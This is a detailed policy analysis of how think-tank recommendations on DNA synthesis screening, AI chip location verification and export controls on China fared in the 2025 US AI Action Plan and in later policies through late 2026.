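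Carter and Teran wanted the government to strengthen the framework and commit to updating it every two years. They also wanted the United States to lead on screening abroad, because a dangerous order can go to a supplier in any country and American companies compete with foreign ones that may not screen.

The most technical requests came from the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), a nonprofit partnership of researchers and organizations in the field. It asked for money for NIST to study how well AI-generated sequences could evade screening, and for standards to detect and label them. It also wanted an agency or outside partner to develop ways to verify how well suppliers screen, whereas Johns Hopkins had asked to keep a system based on suppliers' own statements.

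None of the three asked for a law requiring every supplier to screen every customer. IFP's submission had no biosecurity section, though IFP later became one of the main campaigners for such a law.

All three groups also made proposals about AI models themselves, covering both general chatbots and biological AI models, which developers train on data such as DNA and protein sequences and which can design new molecules. Johns Hopkins wanted AISI to build tests for seven "capabilities of concern" that could lead to a mass-casualty event, such as the ability to design new virus subtypes that evade immunity. It also wanted guidance extending the federal policy on dangerous biological research to work done on computers. NTI | bio asked for research on safeguards for biological models and for AI agents working in laboratories. EBRC wanted thresholds for harmful capabilities in advanced biological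 design tools, and a way to test for those capabilities before release.

### What the plan contains

The "Invest in Biosecurity" chapter has three action items, according to the copy in AGORA. The first would require all institutions with federal research funding to use DNA suppliers and synthesis tools with "robust" sequence screening and customer checks, and calls for enforcement mechanisms in place of voluntary attestation. The second would have OSTP bring government and industry together to develop a way for suppliers to share data about potentially fraudulent or malicious customers. The third, on AI tests, also appears in the chapter on model risks.

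The Johns Hopkins request to preserve the framework counts as adopted because the plan supports the same obligation on the same kind of buyer. Its call for enforcement goes further than the center did. EBRC's request for verification counts as weakened. Replacing voluntary attestation implies that someone will check the suppliers, but the plan doesn't specify who or mention AI-generated sequences.

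The Johns Hopkins center's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* says the screening requirement was one of the center's main recommendations, and also claims credit for several of the plan's items on testing AI. It acknowledges that the requirement had other sources. The parts about federal funding and enforcement mirrored a May 2025 executive order, which had renewed the funding rule from Biden's revoked order.

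The Johns Hopkins center had asked for training in both AI and biology. It acknowledged that the plan's item on AI researchers was about recruitment, not training, and urged agencies to make sure that some of the recruits knew biology. The center also wanted the government to test models for pandemic-level dangers first, because nobody can test a model for every biological risk. The plan includes biological weapons in a list of threats but sets no priority among them, so this request also counts as weakened.

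### What Executive Order 14292 had already settled

Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, on 5 May 2025. It is mainly about gain-of-function research, experiments that can make pathogens more dangerous. In it, Trump accuses the Biden administration of allowing this research with too little oversight. The order gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the 2024 screening framework. The White House wanted a version that takes a "commonsense approach" and "effectively encourages" suppliers to screen.

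*NTI's Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise* welcomed the order's screening provisions but warned that other parts threatened research that protects Americans from disease.

The order has one section with no counterpart in the plan. Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* (2025) reproduces this section, which gave OSTP 180 days to develop a strategy for risky research that receives no federal money, including "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable" screening in privately funded settings.

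The data-sharing item was therefore the main new proposal on screening in the plan. It addresses split orders, in which a customer buys harmless-looking fragments from different companies to join later, so that no single supplier sees enough to become suspicious. Hopkins wrote that the old framework had not fully dealt with the problem, and suggested that NIST appoint a third party to run a database where suppliers would report possible split orders. Suppliers couldn't look up one another's customers, which would protect commercial privacy. She thought Congress would probably have to pay for the database.

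This item is hard to trace to the March submissions. Hopkins described data sharing as a recommendation for the revised framework, and the center's earlier defense of the old framework had not mentioned it. EBRC came closer by proposing a partnership for sharing information about threats across the bioeconomy, but it did not single out DNA customers. OSTP was also hearing from outside groups about the revised framework while it finished the plan. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) arrived that July. The idea could easily have reached the drafters that way.

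The submissions may have influenced the order, since OSTP already had them when Trump signed it seven weeks after the comment period closed. But the order's stated reasons all concern laboratory research, and the long political argument over gain-of-function work is enough to explain it. The plan added the argument that screening is a defense against misuse of AI, which the biosecurity groups had made in their submissions.

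### What the plan left out

The plan left out the proposals on biological AI models. It has CAISI test "frontier" systems, which are mostly general-purpose language models. Hopkins argued in her guide that language models and biological models pose different dangers. A language model might lead more people through making a known pathogen, while a biological model might help create a new one that spreads more easily or resists existing drugs and vaccines. She added that the distinction was already blurring, because language models can now operate biological ones.

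The largest biological model at the time was Evo 2, released in February 2025 with 40 billion parameters. It is smaller than frontier language models, so a rule based on size alone would not cover it, even though its training data may give it more worrying abilities in biology. Hopkins wanted CAISI to choose models for testing by factors such as their data, generality and connections to other software. She thought very few would currently qualify, which weakens the objection that testing would burden ordinary research.

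The plan promotes resources for building better biological models, including common standards for biological data, automated laboratories and the genome program on federal land, which is partly meant to supply training data. It attaches no biosecurity conditions to this work. Hopkins suggested keeping potential pandemic pathogens out of the sequencing program or restricting access to their data. Hopkins also wanted automated laboratories to verify samples and keep logs of their users, since these laboratories reduce the skill needed for an experiment.

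The Johns Hopkins center wanted to extend a research oversight policy to computer work. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, that policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. Trump's order of 5 May, issued before the plan came out, told OSTP to revise or replace it.

The plan also omits several smaller requests, including EBRC's proposal to label AI-generated sequences. Google DeepMind has since tried something similar with SynthID Bio, a proof of concept that, according to NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility*, puts a hidden watermark in AI-designed proteins without degrading their function. Such a watermark can identify the output of cooperative developers, but a person who wants to avoid detection can use a different tool.

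The plan also omits the two-year updates that Carter and Teran requested; the May order had called for a review only every four years or as appropriate. The plan weakens their request for leadership abroad as well. Its introductory paragraph calls it essential to work with allies on international adoption once the tools and policies mature, but no action item in the chapter assigns this work to an agency.

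### Fifteen months of waiting

The revised framework was due at the beginning of August 2025, less than two weeks after the plan was released. OSTP missed the deadline and still had not published the framework in October. The plan's strongest biosecurity requirement depended on this document. Without it, nobody could say what "robust" screening meant or how the government would enforce it.

During the delay, the campaign widened beyond biosecurity specialists. In June 2026, IFP and FAI organized an open letter asking legislators to make screening and record-keeping mandatory. According to an account published by HEAL Security, a cybersecurity news site, the letter's supporters included AI skeptics, safety organizations, prominent life scientists and heads of the major AI labs. The letter was a marked shift from the two organizers' 2025 submissions, which devoted far more space to construction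 and competition with China.

That month IFP also published on its website a strategy by the biosecurity nonprofit Sentinel Bio. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) restated the strategy's goals for 2030, which included having more than 80% of suppliers screen both orders and customers, and having 90% of suppliers correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. The strategy also called for enough secrecy that a criminal couldn't easily work out which suppliers were lax.

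In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) attributed the momentum to security concerns in both parties, support from industry, and several biosecurity incidents. A universal rule would help suppliers that already pay for screening, because their competitors could no longer skip it. Hopkins also warned of gridlock in Congress and of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains too much control over its own rules.

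### The policy of November 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, which replaced the 2024 framework. Recipients of federal life sciences funding, and the organizations they pass it to, will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers from "Adherent Suppliers". According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the health department will keep a public list of these suppliers in coordination with the agriculture department. The requirements phase in over 340 days and take full effect in October 2027.

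A supplier must send every order of 50 or more nucleotides through a NIST-verified screener to get on the list. It must also establish who its customers are, report flagged orders to federal authorities and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will write the standards, decide what counts as a sequence of concern, and test screeners and suppliers by trying to get past them. This arrangement is very close to what EBRC proposed in 2025 and makes the plan's phrase about enforcement concrete.

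| | Framework, April 2024 | Plan, July 2025 | National policy, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers covered | Federally funded life sciences researchers | All institutions with federal funding for scientific research | Recipients and subrecipients of federal life sciences funding |
| Proof of screening | Supplier's own statement | Enforcement in place of voluntary attestation | Screener verified by NIST, public list of suppliers |
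| Length of sequence checked | Each stretch of 200 nucleotides, shorter from October 2026 | Not specified | Orders of 50 nucleotides or more |
| Benchtop machines | Checks on their sale | Tools must have robust screening | Machine must refuse jobs that a verified screener has not authorized |
| Information about suspicious customers | Suppliers report suspicious orders | Suppliers also share data with one another | Suppliers and screeners report to federal authorities |

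NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that the policy links compliance to the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. A violator can lose its funding immediately and be barred from federal funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university. These penalties will give universities a strong reason to control what their laboratories buy.

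The policy is narrower than the plan in one way, because it is limited to the life sciences, as in 2024. The plan referred to all institutions with federal money for scientific research, which could be read to include purchases for their privately funded work or for laboratories outside the life sciences.

### Who and what remain uncovered

Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals may still buy from any supplier. The policy encourages screening of all orders, but NTI found no mechanism to enforce this. Suppliers with both federal and private customers might screen everyone for convenience. A supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening, and somebody planning an attack would look for such a supplier.

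*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report based on coverage in *Science*, includes three experts' reactions to the policy. Drew Endy of Stanford considered the move from voluntary screening to verification real progress. Kevin Esvelt of MIT agreed that the policy would make misuse harder, but pointed out that a terrorist could order many fragments below the 50-nucleotide limit from several suppliers and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the policy applies only in the United States and only to new benchtop machines. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buybacks for the many machines already in laboratories, but doesn't require them to.

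Esvelt's objection concerns the split orders the plan had promised to address. Reports to the FBI help when a screener has flagged something, but they are less useful when each order looks innocent. Hopkins had proposed a database to compare such orders. Monrad and colleagues think the danger is more pressing now because new techniques let scientists assemble genomes from very short pieces of DNA. They also warn that AI agents may make many current screening methods inadequate without further patches. They are working on checks for shorter fragments, and say they would move their money and effort elsewhere if screening stopped being a robust defense.

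The foreign gap may be smaller than it looks. Hopkins argued in her 2026 article that foreign suppliers might adopt American standards to keep selling to American customers. That is plausible for companies that depend on American university laboratories, but a supplier that sells only at home has no such incentive.

NIST's duties are "subject to the availability of funding". Endy doubted that the agency would have the money for so much work in so little time. Without NIST's standards and tests, suppliers have no verified screener to use. A later administration could also rewrite the policy, since it rests on an executive order.

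Legislation could close the gaps in coverage and make the rules harder to undo. Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, were pending when the policy came out, and major American synthesis companies have endorsed a law for the whole domestic market. NTI wants Congress to merge the bills and pass the combined version early in the session that begins in January 2027. Its preferred version would cover every supplier, reseller and manufacturer of benchtop synthesizers, whoever the customer is. The Commerce Department would have a year to issue binding rules and would review them every two years, the interval NTI's biosecurity program had requested in its submission.

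## Checking where exported AI chips are

Chip sellers check their customers, but AI chips keep their value after delivery, and the first buyer can pass them on to someone the seller would have refused. IFP, IAPS and FAI all favored technical checks on where chips end up. The plan's one sentence on the idea directs agencies to "explore" it. Sixteen months later, the largest chip company began requiring such checks from some foreign customers, and Congress was close to passing a law on the subject.

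### How chips get to China

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. Smugglers get around the restrictions by buying through third countries. For example, a company in Southeast Asia orders servers that it can lawfully own, then ships them to China. Tom's Hardware's *White House considering chip tracking to curb AI hardware smuggling to China* cites reports that Chinese companies obtained more than $1 billion worth of Nvidia's AI chips this way in three months, with Malaysia and Thailand among the suspected routes. Front companies can also deceive manufacturers. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the Chinese technology company Huawei allegedly used them to get more than 2 million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

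Nvidia no longer disputes that smuggling happens. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China.

An exporter knows the address a chip was delivered to but often little about what happens to it afterwards. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can send inspectors but has few of them, and the Institute for Progress described one smuggled shipment worth almost double the bureau's budget for enforcing export controls. BIS could decide which sites to visit first by using location verification, a technical way to confirm which country a chip is in after its sale.

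### How travel time limits distance

GPS is impractical inside data centers, and a smuggler can lie about an address. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 study the institute cited in its submission, compared several methods and found that one based on network delay was the most promising.

A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and returns it. The signature proves which chip replied, and the server measures how long the exchange took. Nothing travels faster than light, so the time puts an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server:

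maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Suppose a chip is meant to be in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometers from a landmark server in Singapore, and the server receives the chip's reply 8 milliseconds after sending a request. Light travels 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so the chip can be at most 300 × 8 ÷ 2 = 1,200 kilometers away. The real distance is shorter, because signals in fiber-optic cable travel at about two-thirds of that speed and the chip needs some time to sign its reply. This doesn't give the chip's exact location, but it rules out China, since the Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 kilometers from Singapore and a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds.

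A slow reply proves much less. If it takes 25 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 3,750 kilometers away, a range that includes both Kuala Lumpur and southern China. The chip might be in the wrong country, or the network might be busy. Because the test can confirm that a chip is where it should be but can't prove that it isn't, officials would have to follow up on slow or missing replies in some other way.

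A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but can't make it arrive sooner. If a relay computer in Malaysia forwards the server's messages to a chip in China, the signal still has to travel to China and back. To beat the test, the smuggler would have to copy the secret key out of the chip and put it in a machine near the server.

If a chip contacts several servers, officials can estimate its position instead of only setting an upper limit on its distance from one server. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* describes a chip contacting a dozen or more servers and gives a median accuracy of about 60 miles, which is enough to tell Malaysia from China but not always Malaysia from Singapore. These estimates are easier to manipulate than the upper limit, because a chip that selectively delays its replies can appear to be somewhere else.

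### Looser limits for safer chips

IFP wanted to reward companies for building location checks into their products. It accepted that broad bans had slowed China, but thought they weakened American firms and encouraged foreign buyers to design products without American parts. A ban also has no effect on a chip once someone has smuggled it.

IFP instead proposed *conditional export controls*. When BIS found a new smuggling problem, it would tighten its limits, as it does now, but exempt chips with features that prevent smuggling or hinder misuse. Chip companies that added these features could sell more abroad. BIS could set such controls under its existing powers.

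IFP chose a specific loophole as the place to start. In early 2025 a license exception for small orders let companies in most countries receive up to 1,700 chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100, then a leading AI chip. They needed no license, and the exception set no limit for a country as a whole. A smuggler could therefore create 60 shell companies and order 1,700 chips for each:

60 × 1,700 = 102,000 chips

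This was as many chips as the largest data centers then under construction would hold. The arithmetic is right, but the scheme would be hard to carry out. Although the rules would not have stopped the sales, each order would be worth over $40 million at roughly $25,000 a chip, and a seller ought to be curious about a new company that spends so much.

IFP proposed that BIS list the countries it suspected were smuggling hubs and substantially lower the number of ordinary chips a company there could buy each year. Companies could still buy up to 1,700 if the additional chips had geolocation or similar features. IFP did not suggest a figure for the lower cap, but if it were 100, the 60 shell companies could get only 6,000 ordinary chips, and the smuggler would need 1,020 companies to reach 102,000. The smuggler could still order chips with location checks, but BIS would notice when the checks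 stopped confirming that the chips were in the right country.

Two months after IFP's submission, the Commerce Department abandoned the Biden administration's AI diffusion rule, which contained the exception IFP used as an example. BIS could still apply the general idea to any limit on exports.

IFP also described possible future features that would be more intrusive. Chips might record their own use so that officials could detect violations without seeing private data. Companies might sell chips in fixed sets, with slow connections to other sets, so that nobody could combine thousands of them to train a large model. With "offline licensing", a chip would need valid permission to keep working for a given user or in a given place.

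### A study, a registry and tougher hardware

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) was more cautious. It wanted NIST to work with industry to identify hardware features that could help enforce export controls, starting with a feasibility study of delay-based location checks. It also wanted BIS to pilot a central chip registry. The registry would record where each chip should be, and location checks would test whether it was there. IAPS expected a bargain similar to IFP's, in which better tracking would let companies sell to riskier destinations such as the Middle East.

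None of this works well if an attacker can open a chip and take its key. IFP wrote that leading chips were very vulnerable to physical attack, and that they could leak information through side channels such as their electromagnetic emissions. It made three requests:

- The Pentagon's research agency DARPA, or a Pentagon microelectronics program, should run a prize competition for chip and server enclosures that resist tampering or react to it, without much loss of performance.
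- The National Semiconductor Technology Center, a publicly subsidized consortium, should standardize fixes for common weaknesses and make the relevant intellectual property widely available.
- NIST should collect the existing security standards for AI hardware and fill the gaps.

This research would also have protected American data centers from spies, so it had a purpose beyond export controls.

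### What "explore leveraging" commits the government to

Under the plan's chapter on enforcing chip export controls, the Commerce Department, OSTP and the National Security Council are to work with industry to "explore leveraging new and existing location verification features on advanced AI compute". The stated aim is to ensure that the chips are not in countries of concern.

The aim is much firmer than the instruction, which the three bodies could follow by holding a few meetings with chip companies and deciding to do nothing. They have no deadline and no duty to publish what they find, and chip companies have no new obligations. The mention of industry also gives those companies a say in whether the idea goes further. But the word "existing" implies that some chips already have useful features, which Nvidia had not said publicly, and the sentence allowed officials who liked the idea to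 pursue it.

| Request | Made by | In the plan | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility study of location checks | Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | Agencies explore location features with industry | Weakened |
| Pilot chip registry at BIS | Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | Nothing | Dropped |
| Looser limits for chips with security features | Institute for Progress | Nothing | Dropped |
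| Research on tamper-resistant hardware | Institute for Progress | Nothing on chips | Dropped |

The feasibility study is the hardest recommendation to classify as adopted or dropped. "Explore" could well mean a study, but IAPS had named an agency to do it and a particular method to examine. The plan does contain a new effort by the Commerce Department and intelligence agencies to watch for countries where buyers divert chips, but a registry would track individual chips.

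The plan also includes an export program that loosely resembles conditional controls. The program is meant to help companies sell packages of American AI technology to allies through deals that meet government-approved security requirements, but it does not offer a higher export limit in return for a safer chip. On hardware, the plan calls for standards for high-security data centers that handle military and intelligence work, which would do little for chips sold abroad.

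The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) welcomed the plan's "nod to location verification mechanisms" and called them a scalable answer to Chinese smuggling. The plan's commitment was indeed slight. FAI said it had advocated the approach, but it did not link it to its submission, though it did so for several other items. The idea could also have come from Congress, where Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas had introduced the bipartisan Chip Security Act in May 2025, two months before the plan. The bill would require security mechanisms on exported AI chips.

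### Back doors and kill switches

The loudest objection is that a chip is compromised if it reports to the government or to its maker. In August 2025, Nvidia said that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". A back door is a hidden way into a system, and a kill switch would let someone disable the chip remotely. Nvidia argued that either would give hackers a way in, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025).

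China's cyber regulator made a similar accusation and held a meeting with Nvidia over "serious security issues" in the H20, the weaker chip that Nvidia designed for Chinese customers. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) reports that the regulator cited unnamed American AI experts for its claim that Nvidia's chips could reveal their location and be shut down remotely. Nvidia had to reassure Chinese buyers that its chips were not tracking devices while the US government was asking it to consider adding location tracking.

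Supporters of location checks reply that timing a signal does not give the server control of the chip. The check shows which chip it is and roughly where it is, but not what it is computing, and the server cannot turn it off. IFP anticipated the objection in March 2025, when it wrote that security features should not introduce insecure back doors or kill switches.

The distinction holds for simple location checks but less well for other items on IFP's list. A chip that stops working when its license expires has something very like a kill switch, even if nobody can trigger it remotely. Companies may also doubt that the government would stop at location checks. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the House version of the Chip Security Act, plans to introduce a stricter bill requiring licenses to operate advanced chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately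 Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

Advocates sometimes overstate the protection in the current bill. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* claims that the bill "explicitly forbids" back doors, kill switches and spyware. The passage it quotes only bars reading the bill as *requiring* mechanisms that hinder a chip's function, such as a kill switch or geofencing, so a company could still add one voluntarily.

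### Evasion

A smuggler has several options besides stealing a key. The simplest is to disconnect the chip from the internet or never install the software. The chip then fails its check, which gives inspectors a lead, but it may already be in China by then. New software also wouldn't help much with chips that smugglers have already delivered.

Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) repeats several limits reported by Tech Times. The research center CSET puts the accuracy of these checks at about 20 miles at best, so they can't reliably tell neighboring data centers apart. Attackers with enough resources could make a chip appear to be in a permitted place. Nvidia's tool supports signed proof of identity only on its two newest chip families, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. That may be Nvidia's choice rather than a technical limit, since Transformer's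 *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* mentions a successful demonstration on the older H100.

These weaknesses matter less if the goal is to make smuggling expensive. A smuggling ring that has to crack open 100,000 chips, rather than one in a laboratory, loses much of its profit. The tamper-resistant enclosures that IFP wanted would raise smugglers' costs further, so dropping the hardware research also weakens the one idea that the plan kept.

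Location checks don't detect remote use. A Chinese company can rent chips in a Malaysian data center over the internet, and every check will correctly show that the chips are in Malaysia. BIS needs separate rules for remote use, with checks on customers instead of machines.

### Cost and feasibility

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia seems to have been less worried in private. Foster told MIT Technology Review that the company's representatives answered his technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this", though never in writing. Foster wants the bill to pass, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account.

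Other evidence supports him. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that the chips already have the hardware they need to communicate, so Nvidia would only have to update their firmware (built-in software). A former Intel firmware engineer quoted in the article didn't think this would be much work. Earlier research found that fewer than 500 landmark servers could give good location accuracy worldwide. Somebody would have to run and guard those servers, but they would cost little compared with the sales at stake.

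Delays for honest customers may be a more serious problem. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an Illinois server company with a hub in Malaysia, said new export rules were adding a layer of compliance for customers who had already passed screening. He was willing to adopt Nvidia's tracking software if it would help those customers get approval. IFP had this incentive in mind, but BIS has not promised faster approval to anyone who uses the software.

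The bill also allows cheaper methods. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* praised it for letting companies choose between physical checks and software. But with that flexibility, the law might not lead to location verification at all.

### Where things stood in December 2026

After the plan came out, Tom's Hardware reported that early White House discussions included delay-based location checks. But the Commerce Department's main action, in November 2026, was to issue new licensing rules. According to Martin, these require a license to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, because of the higher risk of diversion. The rules also cover remote access. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, reports that overseas data centers now need a license to supply Chinese companies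 with more than a set amount of computing power.

Nvidia has gone further than the plan asked. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, free software that lets customers monitor their chips. On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang's Senate hearing, it said it would require foreign "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) to use the software. They will have to verify the location and identity of their products for BIS audits. The software relies partly on communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia will also continue to inspect customers' sites.

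Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 chips, about as many as IFP's 60 hypothetical shell companies could have bought. It did not say when the requirement starts, which chips it covers, or what will happen to customers that refuse. Nvidia is also policing its own customers, and BIS may see the data only when it conducts an audit.

Congress may soon replace this arrangement with a legal duty. On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to attach the Chip Security Act and two other export bills to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee approved in March. That version would give the Commerce Department a year, up from 180 days in the original bill, to require a security mechanism on exported AI chips, and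 periodic inspections would satisfy this requirement. Rehman, a blogger with no legal background, sensibly argues that inspections should be random, since a company that knows the date can move its chips. The committee's version would also allow, but not require, the department to keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip, much like the registry that IAPS proposed.

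## Limits on chip sales to China and their enforcement

Location checks help only against sales that the rules forbid, and in 2025 the government changed the rules on which chips Chinese companies could buy more than once. IFP and IAPS had both asked it to restrict the H20, which Nvidia designed to stay within the American limits. The government restricted the chip in April but reversed that decision in July, nine days before the plan came out. The two groups also wanted a stronger BIS with more ways to catch smugglers. The plan includes some of what they requested for BIS, and one export control that neither group had requested.

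### Why the H20's memory matters

American controls mainly measured how fast a chip calculates. The H20 calculates at about a seventh of the speed of the H100, so it is a poor choice for training a large model. Running a finished model, which engineers call inference, is a different job. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. With a single user, the chip can spend more time waiting for data than calculating. Its speed then depends on its memory bandwidth, the amount of data it can read per second:

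maximum tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ size of the model

An H20 reads 4.0 terabytes, or 4,000 gigabytes, per second. It can therefore get through a 70-gigabyte model 4,000 ÷ 70 ≈ 57 times a second. The same sum gives these results for other chips, including the H200, a stronger model that Nvidia later sold to China:

| Chip | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Maximum tokens per second |
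|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese chip in early 2025, according to IFP | 1.6 | 23 |
| IFP's proposed limit | 2.0 | 29 |
| H100 | 3.35 | 48 |
| H20 | 4.0 | 57 |
| H200 | 4.8 | 69 |

The H20 comes out about 19% ahead of the H100, close to the 20% advantage that IFP gave it, but this is the best case for the H20. A commercial service can read the model from memory once to serve many users, so computing speed matters more and the H20's advantage shrinks or disappears.

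IFP thought inference chips had become more important for two reasons. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 improve their answers by doing far more computing before they reply. Developers also use existing models to write training data for the next ones, so chips that are good at running models also help build them.

IFP proposed that BIS restrict any data center chip packaged with high-bandwidth memory that provides more than 2 terabytes per second. This limit would have cut Chinese buyers off only from chips better than those they could get at home, but BIS would have had to raise it as Chinese chips improved.

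IAPS asked BIS to control the H20 "and equivalents", without giving a threshold, and to review whether some consumer graphics cards needed stricter limits. It argued that AI companies use an estimated 60–80% of their computing power to serve customers, so a Chinese company short of inference chips would have to choose between serving customers and doing research. IAPS expected the controls to affect deployment immediately, whereas limits on training take years to show an effect.

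### From the H20 to the H200

On 9 April 2025, less than four weeks after the comment period closed, the government told Nvidia that it would need a license to sell the H20 to China. According to Nvidia's securities filing, the requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or the speed of its connections to other chips. This is close to IFP's reasoning, but with the memory bandwidth limit at 4 terabytes per second instead of 2. Anthropic's submission asked for the same restriction as IFP and IAPS, and leading members of the House committee on China had been pressing for it since January.

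On 14 July Nvidia announced that officials had assured the company that they would grant the licenses. The White House published the plan on 23 July, and its export control chapters don't name the H20 or any other chip. The text in AGORA describes denying adversaries advanced computing as "a matter of both geostrategic competition and national security", which is an argument for the April decision and against the July one. The request to control the H20 counts as contradicted by the administration's actions rather than by the plan.

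The July decision led to few sales. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from selling such chips in China, but Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 calculates as fast as the H100 and has more than twice the bandwidth that IFP wanted to permit. From January 2026 officials reviewed applications one by one, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (Reuters, via AsiaOne, 2026). The chips had to travel from Taiwan through the United States, where the government collected a 25% tariff.

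On 19 November 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee released license records that first made public how many chips the government had approved for China. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that BIS had approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips, out of 3.4 million that companies had asked to send. Tencent and its subsidiaries could buy 150,000 and Alibaba 75,000. Both are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, although the Pentagon added some approved buyers only after they had received their licenses.

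The U.S. records of AI chip approvals for China cover licenses from December 2025 to May 2026 and are labeled "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), so they are not evidence of deliveries.

Deliveries were much smaller, at least at first. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress on 14 July 2026 that there had been "minimal exports" of the H200 (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). By August China was issuing its own import licenses case by case, and each buyer had to keep most of its allowance outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of these chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October.

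AsiaOne also repeats an earlier Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so those chips had already left American control. The number is hard to reconcile with the $2.4 billion in Nvidia's accounts, which would cover fewer than 100,000 chips at roughly $25,000 each.

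Nvidia stopped the shipments in November 2026. Colette Kress, who had become interim chief executive when Jensen Huang resigned the week before, announced the halt on 17 November without giving a reason or saying whether it was permanent. American policy had not changed, and licenses were still available, though the country's most advanced chips still could not be sold to China.

### More money, informers and lawsuits

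Whatever the limits are, BIS has to enforce them, and IFP called the bureau chronically underfunded and understaffed. BIS had asked Congress for an additional $32 million for 2025, about a quarter of the price of one F-35 fighter jet. IFP wanted Congress to pay, and suggested three other ways to strengthen enforcement if it preferred not to rely on the budget alone:

- BIS could charge fees for some licenses. IFP's example was a license exception for certain advanced chips that obliged BIS to examine every shipment.
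- It could keep part of the fines it collects and use them to reward people who report large smuggling operations. The model was the Securities and Exchange Commission's fund, which pays informers 10–30% of the money collected in big cases.
- Private citizens could sue violators on the government's behalf and keep a share of the penalty, as the False Claims Act allows.

Rewards would encourage tips from people BIS can't reach. A warehouse manager in Malaysia may know where a shipment went, but has no reason to tell an American agency and perhaps good reason not to. A 20% share of a $10 million fine would pay the manager $2 million. Private lawsuits look less promising against smugglers, because a shell company set up to buy one batch of servers may have no money left to pay damages. They would work better against established distributors and server makers with assets in the United States.

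IAPS also wanted a whistleblower program funded by penalties, but put more weight on cooperation between agencies. BIS would lead a joint task force with the Justice, State and Homeland Security departments and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The intelligence office would map smuggling networks and weak points in chip distribution so BIS could send its few investigators to the right places.

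The plan includes the intelligence part, with a new effort by the Commerce Department and intelligence officials to watch for countries where buyers divert chips. The results "could then be used" to expand end-use monitoring, in which officials check that a buyer still has the goods and uses them as promised. The plan gives special attention to risky countries without a BIS export control officer, an official posted abroad to make such checks. This is sensible, but it adds unfunded work for BIS, which IFP already considered too small.

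| Request | Made by | In the plan | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| License requirement for the H20 | IFP and IAPS | Nothing, after officials agreed to resume sales | Contradicted |
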